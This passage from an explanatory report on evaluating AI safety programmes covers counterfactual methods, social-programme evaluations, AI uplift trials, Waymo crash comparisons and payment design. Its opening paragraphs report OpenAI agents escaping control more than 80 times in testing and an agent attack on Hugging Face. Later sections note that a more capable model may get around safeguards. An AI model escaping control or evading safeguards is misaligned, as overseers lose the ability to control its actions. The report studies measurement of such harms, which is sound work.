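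Most legal deadlines for reporting an incident start when the developer learns of it, so they would have applied only to those 30 days. A developer with poor monitoring could meet every deadline and still leave victims unaware for months. Publishing the time from occurrence to discovery separately from the time from discovery to notification would reveal this delay, though only for incidents that the developer eventually finds.

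The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these were cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Comparing this count with Anthropic's four disclosed intrusions doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are 20 times as dangerous, because a loss of control is probably a broader category than an intrusion, and OpenAI had searched its old records intensively after a public disaster.

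The 80 cases also come without a total number of test runs, so readers can't calculate a rate. The experiment behind the Hugging Face attack launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR, and OpenAI ran many others. Eighty losses of control in 100,000 test runs would be 800 per million, while 80 in 100 million would be fewer than one per million.

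## Measuring impacts: what would have happened otherwise

Even a complete and honestly reported incident rate can't show whether a safety programme lowered it. That requires an estimate of what the rate would have been without the programme. In the invented example, the estimate was 30 unauthorised actions per million sessions, based on observing a similar developer. Evaluators can make such estimates in several ways, each of which is open to error or gaming.

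### Four ways to estimate a counterfactual

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the programme. The developer could give a random half of its customers agents with the programme's improvements and leave the rest with the old ones. If the rates are 25 and 30, the impact is 5. The method assumes that, apart from the programme, the groups differ only by chance. Randomising makes that true at the start, but it may not stay true. Customers whose agents wipe a database may cancel, and a developer that drops them from the new agents' group will make those agents look safer. The developer could also measure ten kinds of harm and report only the one that improved. The usual defences are to publish the analysis plan in advance and to count every customer in the group they were originally assigned to.

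Difference-in-differences, the method behind that 30, compares the change in one group with the change in another. With the funded developer first:

impact = (25 − 40) − (30 − 40) = −5

The minus sign means five fewer unauthorised actions per million sessions. This method allows the two developers to start at different rates, but it assumes that their rates would have moved in parallel without the programme. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of comparison developer and on what "parallel" means. In every case in the table, the funded developer's rate falls from 40 to 25.

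| Comparison developer | Before | After | Actions prevented, if both would have fallen by the same number of points | Actions prevented, if both would have fallen by the same percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 60 | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 20 | 18 | 13 | 11 |

At $100,000 per point, the same year of work earns between nothing and $1.3 million. A developer that could choose its comparison afterwards would choose C, which had little room to improve. The funder should set the comparison and the scale before the programme starts, and check that the two companies' rates moved together in earlier years.

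The parallel assumption also fails if the developer joined the programme because it had just had an unusually bad quarter. Suppose its normal rate is 32 and the 40 was partly bad luck. The rate would probably have fallen by 8 points without the programme, which statisticians call regression to the mean, and the formula would include those 8 points in the programme's estimated effect.

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Suppose the developer scores each customer's work for risk from 0 to 100 and gives extra protection to everyone at 50 or above. Customers at 49 and 51 are nearly alike, so if the incident rate is 34 just below the cutoff and 28 just above it, the protection probably lowered the rate by about 6. The method assumes that nobody can move customers across the cutoff and that nothing else changes there. A developer that does the scoring could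 raise its most careful customers from 49 to 51. Chinese companies did something similar when they reported just enough research spending to get a tax cut. An unusually large number of scores just above the cutoff can be a sign of such manipulation. Even without manipulation, the result applies only near the cutoff and reveals little about customers at 95, where the worst incidents may happen.

A matched comparison pairs people who got the programme with similar people who didn't. When there are many characteristics to match, evaluators often combine them into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with those characteristics would join. The method assumes that no unmeasured difference affects the result. That is doubtful when people choose whether to join, since customers who opt for a safer agent may already write clearer instructions and keep better backups. A developer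 could exploit this by offering the programme to its most careful customers and leaving carefulness off the list of characteristics. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix the error, because it comes from a difference nobody recorded.

A randomised trial is usually the most convincing of the four methods, but it needs an intervention that a company can give to some people and withhold from others. If the programme changes how the developer trains every model, there may be no customers still using the old agents for comparison.

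### The Troubled Families Programme

After riots in England in August 2011, the prime minister promised to "turn around" the country's 120,000 most troubled families by 2015. Local councils carried out the resulting programme, which began in April 2012 with a budget of £448 million. A family qualified if it had a child missing school, an adult on out-of-work benefits, and problems with crime or antisocial behaviour. It also qualified if it had two of these plus either high costs to the public or serious health problems.

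*The Troubled Families programme* (National Audit Office, 2016) describes how the government paid councils up to £4,000 per family, with part of the payment depending on results.

| | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for taking on a family | £3,200 | £2,400 | £1,600 |
| Maximum reward for results | £800 | £1,600 | £2,400 |

A council earned the full reward if an adult left benefits for continuous work. It earned seven-eighths if the family met whichever of three targets applied. The targets were for each child to have fewer than three exclusions from school and less than 15 percent unauthorised absence over three terms, for antisocial behaviour to fall by 60 percent in six months, and for youth offending to fall by a third in six months. Either result counted as turning a family around. Councils didn't have to show that the improvement lasted any longer.

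By May 2015, councils had claimed success for 116,654 families out of a target of 117,910, or 98.9 percent. Of these, 104,733 met the crime and school targets and 11,921 had an adult who moved into work. The government announced that it had turned around nearly all the families it had promised to help. It paid councils £378 million in fees and rewards.

The denominator inflated this result. The government had asked for 117,910 families, but it had also encouraged councils to take on extra ones in case some failed. *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Day, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reports that councils had worked with 129,124 families by December 2014. With that denominator, the success rate was about 90 percent.

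False claims don't explain much of it. Councils declared their own results, but officials checked 2,367 claims and found 115 invalid, just under 5 percent. (Councils found another 214 invalid claims when officials asked them to look again.) If 5 percent of all claims were invalid, councils would still have met about 94 percent of the target.

Day and colleagues led the independent evaluation, which the government commissioned and published in October 2016. In one part, Bewley, George and colleagues (2016) compared families using national records on benefits, jobs, schooling, child welfare and crime. They used propensity scores to find a comparison group, and separately compared families still on the waiting list with families who had already started. Another part surveyed 495 families about nine months after they joined and 314 families who were about to join or had just joined.

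The National Institute of Economic and Social Research, which analysed the records, reports in *The trouble with the Troubled Families Programme* that the evaluators found no consistent evidence that the programme had any significant or systematic effect on its main objectives. Community Care's *Troubled Families scheme ‘had no significant impact’* (2016) quotes the evaluators' explanation that "similar changes were observed for comparable non-participants".

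### How both results can be true

The 99 percent figure is an outcome and the evaluators' finding is an impact, so both can be true if most of the families that met the targets would have done so without the programme.

Regression to the mean probably accounts for part of the improvement. Councils took on families when things were going badly, for example within a year of a child's offence. If a teenager committed one offence before the programme and none in the next six months, that counts as a 100 percent reduction in offending, whether or not a key worker helped.

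The timing of claims would have pushed the number up further. Suppose a family has an even chance of meeting the targets in any six-month period, and its luck in one period doesn't affect the next. A council that checks six times over three years and claims the first time the family qualifies will succeed in

1 − 0.5⁶ = 98.4 percent

of cases. Real families' problems persist from one period to the next, and many families joined late, so this overstates the effect. But it shows how a rule that asks for one good spell, at a time of the council's choosing, can produce a success rate close to 100 percent without anybody cheating.

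The government made the same mistake in March 2015, when it estimated that the programme had already saved taxpayers £1.2 billion. It multiplied 105,671 families by £11,200, the average saving per family in seven areas. That saving was the difference between a family's cost to public services in the year before the programme and in the year after. According to the National Audit Office, the estimate did not account for the cost of the programme or the savings that would have happened anyway. The government's own 2012 review of earlier family projects had already warned that many of the studies lacked a comparison group.

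### The evaluation's weaknesses and the second phase

The lack of consistent evidence of an effect doesn't show that the programme had none. Bewley and colleagues relied on councils' incomplete records of who had taken part, and could not link everyone to the national databases. They followed people for only 12 to 18 months after they joined, so they could have missed benefits that took longer to appear. Councils had also built the programme mostly from services they already ran, and some comparison families may have had similar help under another name. If so, the evaluators measured what the programme added to ordinary services. A funder should want to know that, but it doesn't show whether helping families works.

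The Institute for Government's *Troubled Families takeaways* points out some positive results. Families on the programme were significantly more likely than the comparison group to say they were managing well financially and felt confident that their worst problems were over. These answers deserve some weight because feeling in control is valuable in itself. But the survey's design may partly explain the difference. The comparison families were just about to start the programme, so many were probably near their lowest point, while the others had had nine months to recover.

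Even allowing for these weaknesses, the claim that the programme turned around 99 percent of families is not credible, because an effect that large would almost certainly have shown up in poor data too.

In its reply, *The first Troubled Families Programme an overview*, the government pointed to the first evaluation's limitations and promised a new one that would address them, with new data every six months and five years of follow-up. The second phase ran from 2015 to 2020 and covered up to 400,000 more families with a wider range of problems. It paid a fixed £1,000 for taking on a family and £800 for "significant and sustained progress" or continuous work. This time, evaluators had data from all 149 upper-tier councils, according to *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015 to 2020*.

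The second phase had better results. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015-2020* (2019) reports that 19 to 24 months after joining, 1.7 percent of children on the programme were in care, compared with 2.5 percent of a matched group. For adults sentenced to prison, the figures were 1.2 and 1.6 percent. The proportion of children in care was about a third lower, or eight fewer children in every thousand. That is a believable result for a programme of this kind, unlike the earlier figure of 99 percent. But these are matched comparisons, so an unmeasured difference between the groups could explain some of the gap. They also don't show that the first phase worked, because the second phase had different families, different payments and a longer follow-up.

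### Randomised trials of AI uplift

Human uplift trials can also be randomised. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran what was then the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could be misused (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

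Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is well within what chance would produce. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and tended to complete more of the steps in each one. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than doubling it. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

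A study of on-screen work had a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. It is evidently easier to get answers from a chatbot than to learn manual skills from one. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

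The trial is good evidence about beginners using models from mid-2025, but much weaker evidence about today's far more capable models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

A company that wanted a reassuring result could bias such a trial by setting tasks so hard that almost nobody in either group succeeds. The two groups would then score about the same however useful the AI was. Active Site seems to have come close to this by accident, because its tasks proved harder than it had expected from pilot tests and expert advice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include major AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues had also registered their main measure in advance and counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures,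 which left little room to bias the result later.

The models in the trial ran without their usual safety filters. A third group using the models with the filters on would show how much the filters reduce people's success. Suppose 20 percent of people succeed without AI, 40 percent with unfiltered AI and 25 percent with filtered AI. The unfiltered model's uplift is 20 percentage points, and the filters remove 15 of them. This reduction would measure the impact of safety work, but only for people who try no harder than the volunteers to get round the filters.

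Developers can also use simulation to estimate what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI, for example, replayed a past incident through new safeguards. However, the agents might have acted differently if those safeguards had been in place at the time.

### Waymo and human drivers

Self-driving cars provide the most developed comparison between the harm an AI system does in everyday use and the harm people would have done instead. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its mileage and regularly updates its own comparison with human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Per million miles, they were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That is a reduction of 82 percent, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone,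 the reduction was 95 percent.

The 3.77 is an estimated counterfactual. To get it, Waymo took police-reported crashes from the counties where it operates, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 percent, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

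Waymo has an obvious interest in the answer. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the company's figures but quotes a supporter who concedes that they would be more credible if they came from someone else. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, has since done its own study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024.

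Their main difficulty was that companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report real crashes. So they read the description of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22 percent of 736 incidents involving several companies. They counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, and human drivers would have had about 203. Their judgments are subjective, as they acknowledge, but they would have had to wrongly exclude nearly 140 Waymo crashes for Waymo's crash rate to equal that of human drivers.

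The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of only 35 percent there, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. They cover different years and kinds of crash, but the comparison group probably matters too. Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same busy parts of the city. The IIHS comparison uses the whole urban area, including Oakland, where average driving is probably easier than in central San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark seems fairer here, even though Waymo built it, and outsiders can check the calculation using Waymo's published data.

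### Better than which driver?

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Phil Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, argues in Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* for comparing Waymo instead with a "careful and competent" driver, who would slow down near a school before any child ran into the road. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on current road safety, and that nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

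Both positions make sense because they answer different questions. Without Waymo, a mixture of good and bad drivers would have been on the road. Koopman's careful driver is a standard that a regulator could reasonably require, but it isn't a counterfactual. The best counterfactual might be the taxi and ride-hailing drivers whom Waymo replaces, but Waymo found no public data on their crashes and mileage that would allow a full comparison.

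Newer cars are another possible benchmark, since they have better safety equipment than the average car. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo analysed insurance claims over 25.3 million miles using both benchmarks. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the latest cars, so the change of benchmark made hardly any difference.

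Empty cars also bias comparisons of injuries. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample had nobody aboard. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that somebody was hurt in 28 percent of the more serious crashes of driverless cars from several companies, compared with 66 percent of similar human crashes. The figure for driverless cars with people in them was 44 percent, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap. Jang studied how bad crashes were, not how often they happened, so this doesn't show that empty cars account for 42 percent of Waymo's advantage. Waymo also reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened, a measure that depends much less on whether anyone is in the car.

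An estimate of impact should include injuries avoided because the car was empty, even though they aren't evidence of better driving. It should also include the miles the car drives empty. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that adjusting for miles driven doesn't settle whether a comparison is valid, and one reason is that the number of miles can change. Suppose a robotaxi drives 1.6 miles for every mile its passenger would otherwise have gone by car, because it has to travel between customers. At Waymo's rate, it would have 1.07 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 3.77, a reduction of 72 percent instead of 82. If the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, the robotaxi trip probably adds to the number of crashes.

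AI agents have no equivalent of these benchmarks. Police forces have recorded car crashes for decades, but no agency counts how often office workers delete the wrong folder or open files they have no permission to see. The invented developer can compare its agents with older agents or with a competitor's, but it can't yet show whether 25 unauthorised actions per million sessions is more or fewer than people would have taken.

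## The cost and delay of measuring impacts

Estimating what would have happened without a safety programme can require studying a huge number of people over several years, especially if the harm is rare. By then the developer may have replaced the product, and the funder may have had to decide whether to renew the contract.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a randomised trial compares two groups of equal size. Let p₁ be the share of people harmed without the programme and p₂ the share harmed with it. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

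n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5 percent if the programme has no effect. The 0.84 sets the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting the effect if it is as large as expected, at 80 percent. For a fall from 10 percent to 8 percent, the part in square brackets is 0.1636 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so each group needs about 3,200 people.

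| True effect | People or sessions per group | Harmful events in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 5% | 430 | 65 |
| From 10% to 8% | 3,200 | 580 |
| From 10% to 9% | 13,500 | 2,600 |
| From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 | 470,000 | 71 |
| From 30 to 25 per million | 17 million | 950 |

Detecting a small effect takes a large sample because the formula for sample size divides by the square of the difference. A study therefore needs about four times as many people to detect a fall of one percentage point as to detect a fall of two.

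Rare harms are hard to study because most people in a trial never experience one. Detecting a halving of the risk takes roughly 70 harmful events whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, but at 1 in 10,000, a trial needs nearly a million people to see that many.

The last row shows the invented developer's programme, which lowered the rate of unauthorised actions from 30 to 25 per million sessions. A company with hundreds of millions of sessions a day could collect enough data to detect this reduction within hours. One with 100,000 sessions a day would need almost a year.

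Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that sessions are independent. A customer who writes careless instructions will do so repeatedly. If the developer assigns whole customers to each group, it should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per customer and ρ is the correlation between one customer's sessions. With 1,000 sessions per customer and a correlation of only 0.001, the required sample nearly doubles.

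### What a trial costs

The cost of a large trial depends mainly on whether someone already collects the data it needs. GO Lab, an Oxford University research centre that studies outcome-based contracts, describes administrative data as cheap and highly accurate, but warns that it may not exist or may not fit the question. Evaluators can collect their own data to fit the question, but this is expensive. If an interview costs $200 and a record lookup costs $2, the data for a trial with 6,400 people would cost $1.28 million from interviews and $12,800 from records.

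*Rigorous Program Evaluations on a Budget* (2012) describes five randomised trials of social programmes. Each trial cost between $50,000 and $300,000. The researchers kept costs down by using existing data, such as pupils' test scores, arrests and health spending. The examples were meant to show how cheap a good trial can be, so they aren't a guide to the average cost.

Whether a trial is worth $300,000 depends on the decision it could change. Suppose the funder thinks there's a one-in-four chance that the developer's programme has no effect, and a trial would reliably reveal this before the funder spends another $1.3 million on the programme. The trial would then save $325,000 on average, so it would barely be worth running at $300,000 but clearly worth running if it cost $50,000.

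A trial of unauthorised actions by AI agents could be cheap, because developers already have logs of what their agents do. Trials of what people can do with AI have no such records. For example, Active Site asked the novices in its laboratory trial for nearly 24,000 hours. At $50 an hour, their time alone would cost $1.2 million.

### Seven years in Peterborough

More money can't remove all of the delay, because the harm needs time to occur, someone has to gather the data, and evaluators have to analyse it. A prison project in England shows how these delays add up.

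A social impact bond is a contract in which private investors pay for a service and a government repays them if it works. The first began in 2010 at Peterborough prison. Social Finance, a nonprofit, raised £5 million for the One Service, in which caseworkers and volunteers helped men who had served sentences of less than a year. The plan was to help three cohorts of about 1,000 men each.

According to the Ministry of Justice's *Social Impact Bond Payment by Results Pilot at HMP Peterborough*, investors would be repaid if reconvictions fell by at least 7.5 percent across the whole pilot, compared with similar prisoners released elsewhere. A fall of 10 percent in a single cohort would trigger an early payment. Evaluators also counted prisoners who refused the One Service's help, so it couldn't improve its result by choosing the easiest cases.

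| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | The bond begins |
| July 2014 | The third cohort starts, under a fixed fee instead of payment by results |
| August 2014 | First cohort's result: 8.4 percent fewer reconvictions |
| July 2017 | Second cohort's result: 9.7 percent fewer. Combined result: 9.0 percent fewer. Social Finance announces full repayment |

The Peterborough Social Impact Bond took about four years to produce its first result and about seven to repay investors. Evaluators counted offences committed within 12 months of release and allowed another six months for the courts to convict (Dorsett 2017, *HMP Peterborough Social Impact Bond*). The second cohort had presumably closed by July 2014, so the 18 months for the last men in it would have ended around January 2016.

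The final result came about a year and a half after that. A review of the evaluation method, which the ministry commissioned after the first result, caused part of the delay. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Peterborough Social Impact Bond Reduces Reoffending by 8.4%* (2014), a press release from one of the investors, gave 2016 as the expected year of payment.

Even after seven years, the size of the effect was uncertain. Dorsett estimated that reconvictions fell by about 7 percent in the first cohort, with a confidence interval from a 17 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. That range implies a standard error of about 5 percentage points for one cohort and 3.6 for two combined. With errors that large, a service that truly cut reconvictions by 9 percent would have missed the 7.5 percent threshold about one time in three, and a service with no effect would have had about a 2 percent chance of earning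 the payment.

When Dorsett and a colleague tried to replicate the first cohort's official figure of 8.4 percent, they got 2.6 percent. The difference isn't statistically significant, but if the ministry had used the lower figure, the combined result would have been about 6 percent and the investors would have lost their money. Dorsett notes that such variation can have important financial consequences when the payment threshold is fixed.

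Before the pilot had finished, the government also introduced a national policy of compulsory supervision for all prisoners with short sentences, along with its own payments for reducing reconvictions. Civil Society's *Peterborough social impact bond investors repaid in full* (2017) reports that this made it impossible to judge the bond against a control group, because prisoners elsewhere would get help too. It adds that the government had based the new policy partly on the bond's success, although the third cohort's switch to a fixed fee came a month before the first official result.

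### When AI changes faster than the trial

AI developers replace their products much faster than governments replace prison policies. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in 2026. If a developer releases a new model every four months, a trial that starts on release day and follows people for 18 months will end after four newer models have appeared.

The results may still be useful if the trial tests a safeguard that the developer keeps for later models. A check that stops an agent from deleting files without permission might work much the same way for several models. But a more capable model may get around a safeguard that stopped its predecessor, so the developer would have to repeat at least part of the trial.

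Finding people willing to work without AI is also getting harder. In early 2025, a randomised trial by METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers take 19 percent longer on their tasks. METR started a second trial that August with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use.

METR (2026) reports that AI shortened tasks in this trial by an estimated 18 percent for the original programmers and 4 percent for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and believes the true time savings were probably larger.

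One reason is that more programmers refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

If programmers hold back even a few tasks that AI would speed up greatly, a trial can substantially understate the time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take five hours each without AI and 4.5 hours with it, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50 percent. If the programmer submits only the first eight tasks, the measured saving will be 10 percent.

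METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and tasks that participants can't choose. Another option is to assign each programmer to use AI for every task or for none. That would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but METR expects it to make recruitment harder and the results less precise.

These trials measured productivity, but uplift trials and any other comparison with people working without AI could run into the same problem. Safety trials that withhold a new safeguard could face a similar problem, because the customers with the most to lose may refuse to keep using agents without it. Eventually, so few people may work without AI that "a person without AI" is no longer a realistic counterfactual. Evaluators would then do better to compare a new system with an older or rival one.

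### Paying for early results

For impacts that are slow to appear, Besharov proposed managing by earlier outcomes that have a well-supported link to them. A funder could go further and pay for those outcomes. The best evidence on whether this would work comes from job training in the US.

The Job Training Partnership Act funded training for disadvantaged people at more than 600 local centres. The government judged the centres by measures such as trainees' wages and employment when they left and 13 weeks later. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith explain that such systems use early results because following people for years is expensive and gives no quick feedback.

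At 16 of the centres, researchers also ran a randomised trial that followed people for 18 months, and some for 30. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) used this trial to test the government's measures. It divided adult trainees into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as education, race and recent work, and checked whether the groups with better early results had also gained more from the programme.

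The performance measures generally hadn't predicted impact. Of the 32 relationships between measures and impact that Heckman and colleagues report, 20 were negative, and none explained more than 13 percent of the variation in impact. Among women, groups whose average wage on leaving the programme was a dollar an hour higher gained about $578 less from it over 18 months. The employment measures predicted impact somewhat better for men. Measuring results 13 weeks later usually made the predictions worse.

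Heckman and colleagues call some of these relationships perverse, because a centre could improve its score by choosing people who would benefit less. The evidence for a perverse relationship is weaker than the evidence against a strong positive one. Only one of the 32 was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, which is about what chance would produce. The impact estimates for small groups were also imprecise, so a modest link could have gone undetected.

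*Exploring the relationship between performance management and program impact* (Barnow, 2000) used data from the same 16 centres and also found only a weak correspondence. Barnow advised the Department of Labor not to base significant rewards or penalties on the system. Both analyses rely on one trial, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first, but studies of other programmes mostly agree. Of the six studies that Heckman and colleagues list, including Barnow's, four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results.

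Adjusting performance scores for differences between trainees doesn't necessarily make them track impact better. Schochet (2014), in *When Do Regression-Adjusted Performance Measures Track Longer-Term Program Impacts?*, tested this on Job Corps, a federal training programme for young people. The adjustment changed the centres' scores, but they still weren't correlated with impact.

An early outcome can predict a later outcome and still be a poor guide to impact. Someone who has a job 13 weeks after training is probably more likely to have one two years later, but might have found work without the training. A trainee who goes on to further study may look like a failure at 13 weeks but benefit more in the end. An AI funder therefore needs to know whether a programme that raises agents' test scores also prevents incidents, not just whether agents with better scores cause fewer incidents.

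The most favourable of the six studies was of a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. All of the early measures were positively related to the programme's impact on earnings, and results three months after the programme predicted that impact better than results at the end. Heckman and colleagues point out that the trainees were similar and all learned the same job. The closest equivalent in AI might be a single safeguard for agents that all do the same kind of work.

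Payment can also change how people use a programme. Heckman and colleagues give an example with two groups of clients and two services, shown here with made-up units.

| | Classroom training: impact | Classroom training: early score | Job-search help: impact | Job-search help: early score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Group B | 30 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

Staff who want the greatest impact will train group A and give group B job-search help, for a total impact of 140 and a score of 60. Staff who want the highest score will give everyone job-search help, which will raise the score to 80 but reduce the impact to 80.

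These studies don't settle whether paying for early results is worthwhile. Heckman and colleagues examined which applicants centres have a reason to accept. They didn't examine whether targets make staff work harder, but they cite British research that found this effect in small teams and not in large ones. A funder might accept a poor proxy if it made everybody work harder.

GO Lab also warns that providers may lose interest in the final outcome if they can earn a lot from the early steps. A funder should therefore keep early payments modest until it has evidence from several programmes that the proxy predicts impact. The funder in the invented example has only one programme, so it can't estimate that link.

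### Small experiments inside a running programme

At the Moscow conference where Besharov spoke, Jacob Klerman of the research company Abt Associates proposed a cheaper way to measure impact, which Besharov and colleagues summarise. A programme would randomly assign some of its sites to try a small change while the others carried on as before. The programme's normal performance system would already collect nearly all the data needed from both groups. Data collection would therefore add almost no cost, so the experiment could be large enough to detect a small improvement.

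Randomised testing can be quick. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid Cycle Randomized Testing* (2019) describes a health system that completed ten randomised projects in a year. The projects showed that a community health worker programme was targeting patients who were unlikely to benefit. They also uncovered obvious mistakes, such as a flu vaccination reminder that appeared in the operating room.

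AI developers are well placed to run randomized trials, since they can give different customers different versions of an agent and already log the results. If withholding a promising safeguard seems unfair, the developer can introduce it in stages and choose at random which customers get it first. The customers still waiting serve as the comparison group.

The required sample can still be too large. Suppose a small change lowers the invented developer's rate from 25 unauthorised actions per million sessions to 24. Detecting that reduction takes about 385 million sessions in each group, which would be a few days' use for the largest developers and more than most others could collect.

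A small experiment comparing two versions of a programme can help a developer choose the better one, but it doesn't show whether either is much better than no programme, which may be what the funder wants to know. The two groups of agents also have to stay separate, because messages between agents, like those in the Hugging Face attack, could spread the effects of a safeguard or a failure from one group to the other.

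Data that arrives quickly is useful only if managers look at it. Besharov and colleagues describe a study by Bryna Sanger, who selected the 24 local governments with the best measurement practices from a survey of 198. Only eight claimed to look at their data monthly, and three weekly. Even in this group, Sanger found no evidence that measuring performance had improved it.

### The price of waiting for payment

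A holdback is the part of a payment that a funder keeps until a later result is known. It doesn't shorten the wait for the result, but it can be useful even if the model is obsolete by the time the result arrives, because the developer knew in advance that the result would affect its pay.

In the invented contract, the funder pays $1.04 million when the tests are finished and holds back $260,000. The work costs $1.2 million, so the developer has to find $160,000 elsewhere while it waits for the rest. A large company could easily cover this, but a small research group might have to turn down the contract.

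The developer also needs compensation for the delay and the risk. The table shows how large the holdback would have to be for its average value to match $260,000 paid on completion. The figures are based on a 10 percent annual cost of capital for the developer and leave out any extra compensation for uncertainty.

| Wait for the result | If payment is certain | If the chance of payment is 60% |
|---|---|---|
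| 6 months | $273,000 | $454,000 |
| 2 years | $315,000 | $524,000 |
| 7 years | $507,000 | $844,000 |

A six-month delay in payment adds very little to the price of a holdback, but a seven-year delay alone nearly doubles it. The risk of not getting paid adds more than either of the shorter delays, and it depends partly on how noisy the measure is. A funder can therefore make a holdback cheaper by choosing a faster measure or a more precise one.

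Peterborough was close to an extreme holdback. The investors paid the service providers in advance, and their whole return depended on results. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Peterborough Social Impact Bond shown to cut reoffending and make investor returns* reports that the 17 investors got a single payment, equal to their capital plus just over 3 percent a year. At that rate, £100 becomes about £123 after seven years. That seems a low return for the risk of losing everything, but many of the investors were charitable foundations that also wanted the project to succeed. An AI developer's commercial backers would probably ask for much more.

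A contract with a long holdback should also specify what happens if the comparison is no longer possible. If every other developer adopts the same safeguard halfway through, the funder may never learn what difference the programme made. The two sides could agree in advance to use the last valid comparison, or to pay a fixed share of the holdback.

### Insurance as an early price on harm

Insurers have to put a price on harm before it happens. If an insurer thinks a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. The premium will be that amount plus the insurer's costs and profit. A safeguard that halves the chance should make the insurance about $250,000 a year cheaper, and this discount would be an estimate of the safeguard's impact before any harm occurs.

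The estimate is a forecast, and with few past disasters to learn from, the insurer would have to rely on audits, test results and expert judgement. The funder could use many of these too. The insurer's advantage is that it loses money if it is too optimistic, so it has a strong reason to check whether a developer has manipulated its scores.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance makes companies safer and applies the answer to leading AI developers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

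Insurance can make companies less careful because someone else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. For Trout, insurance succeeds when the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh moral hazard. An insurer can charge riskier clients more, make them pay part of each loss, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. It can also fund safety research. But some insurers, competing for customers, have set premiums too low, and some have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

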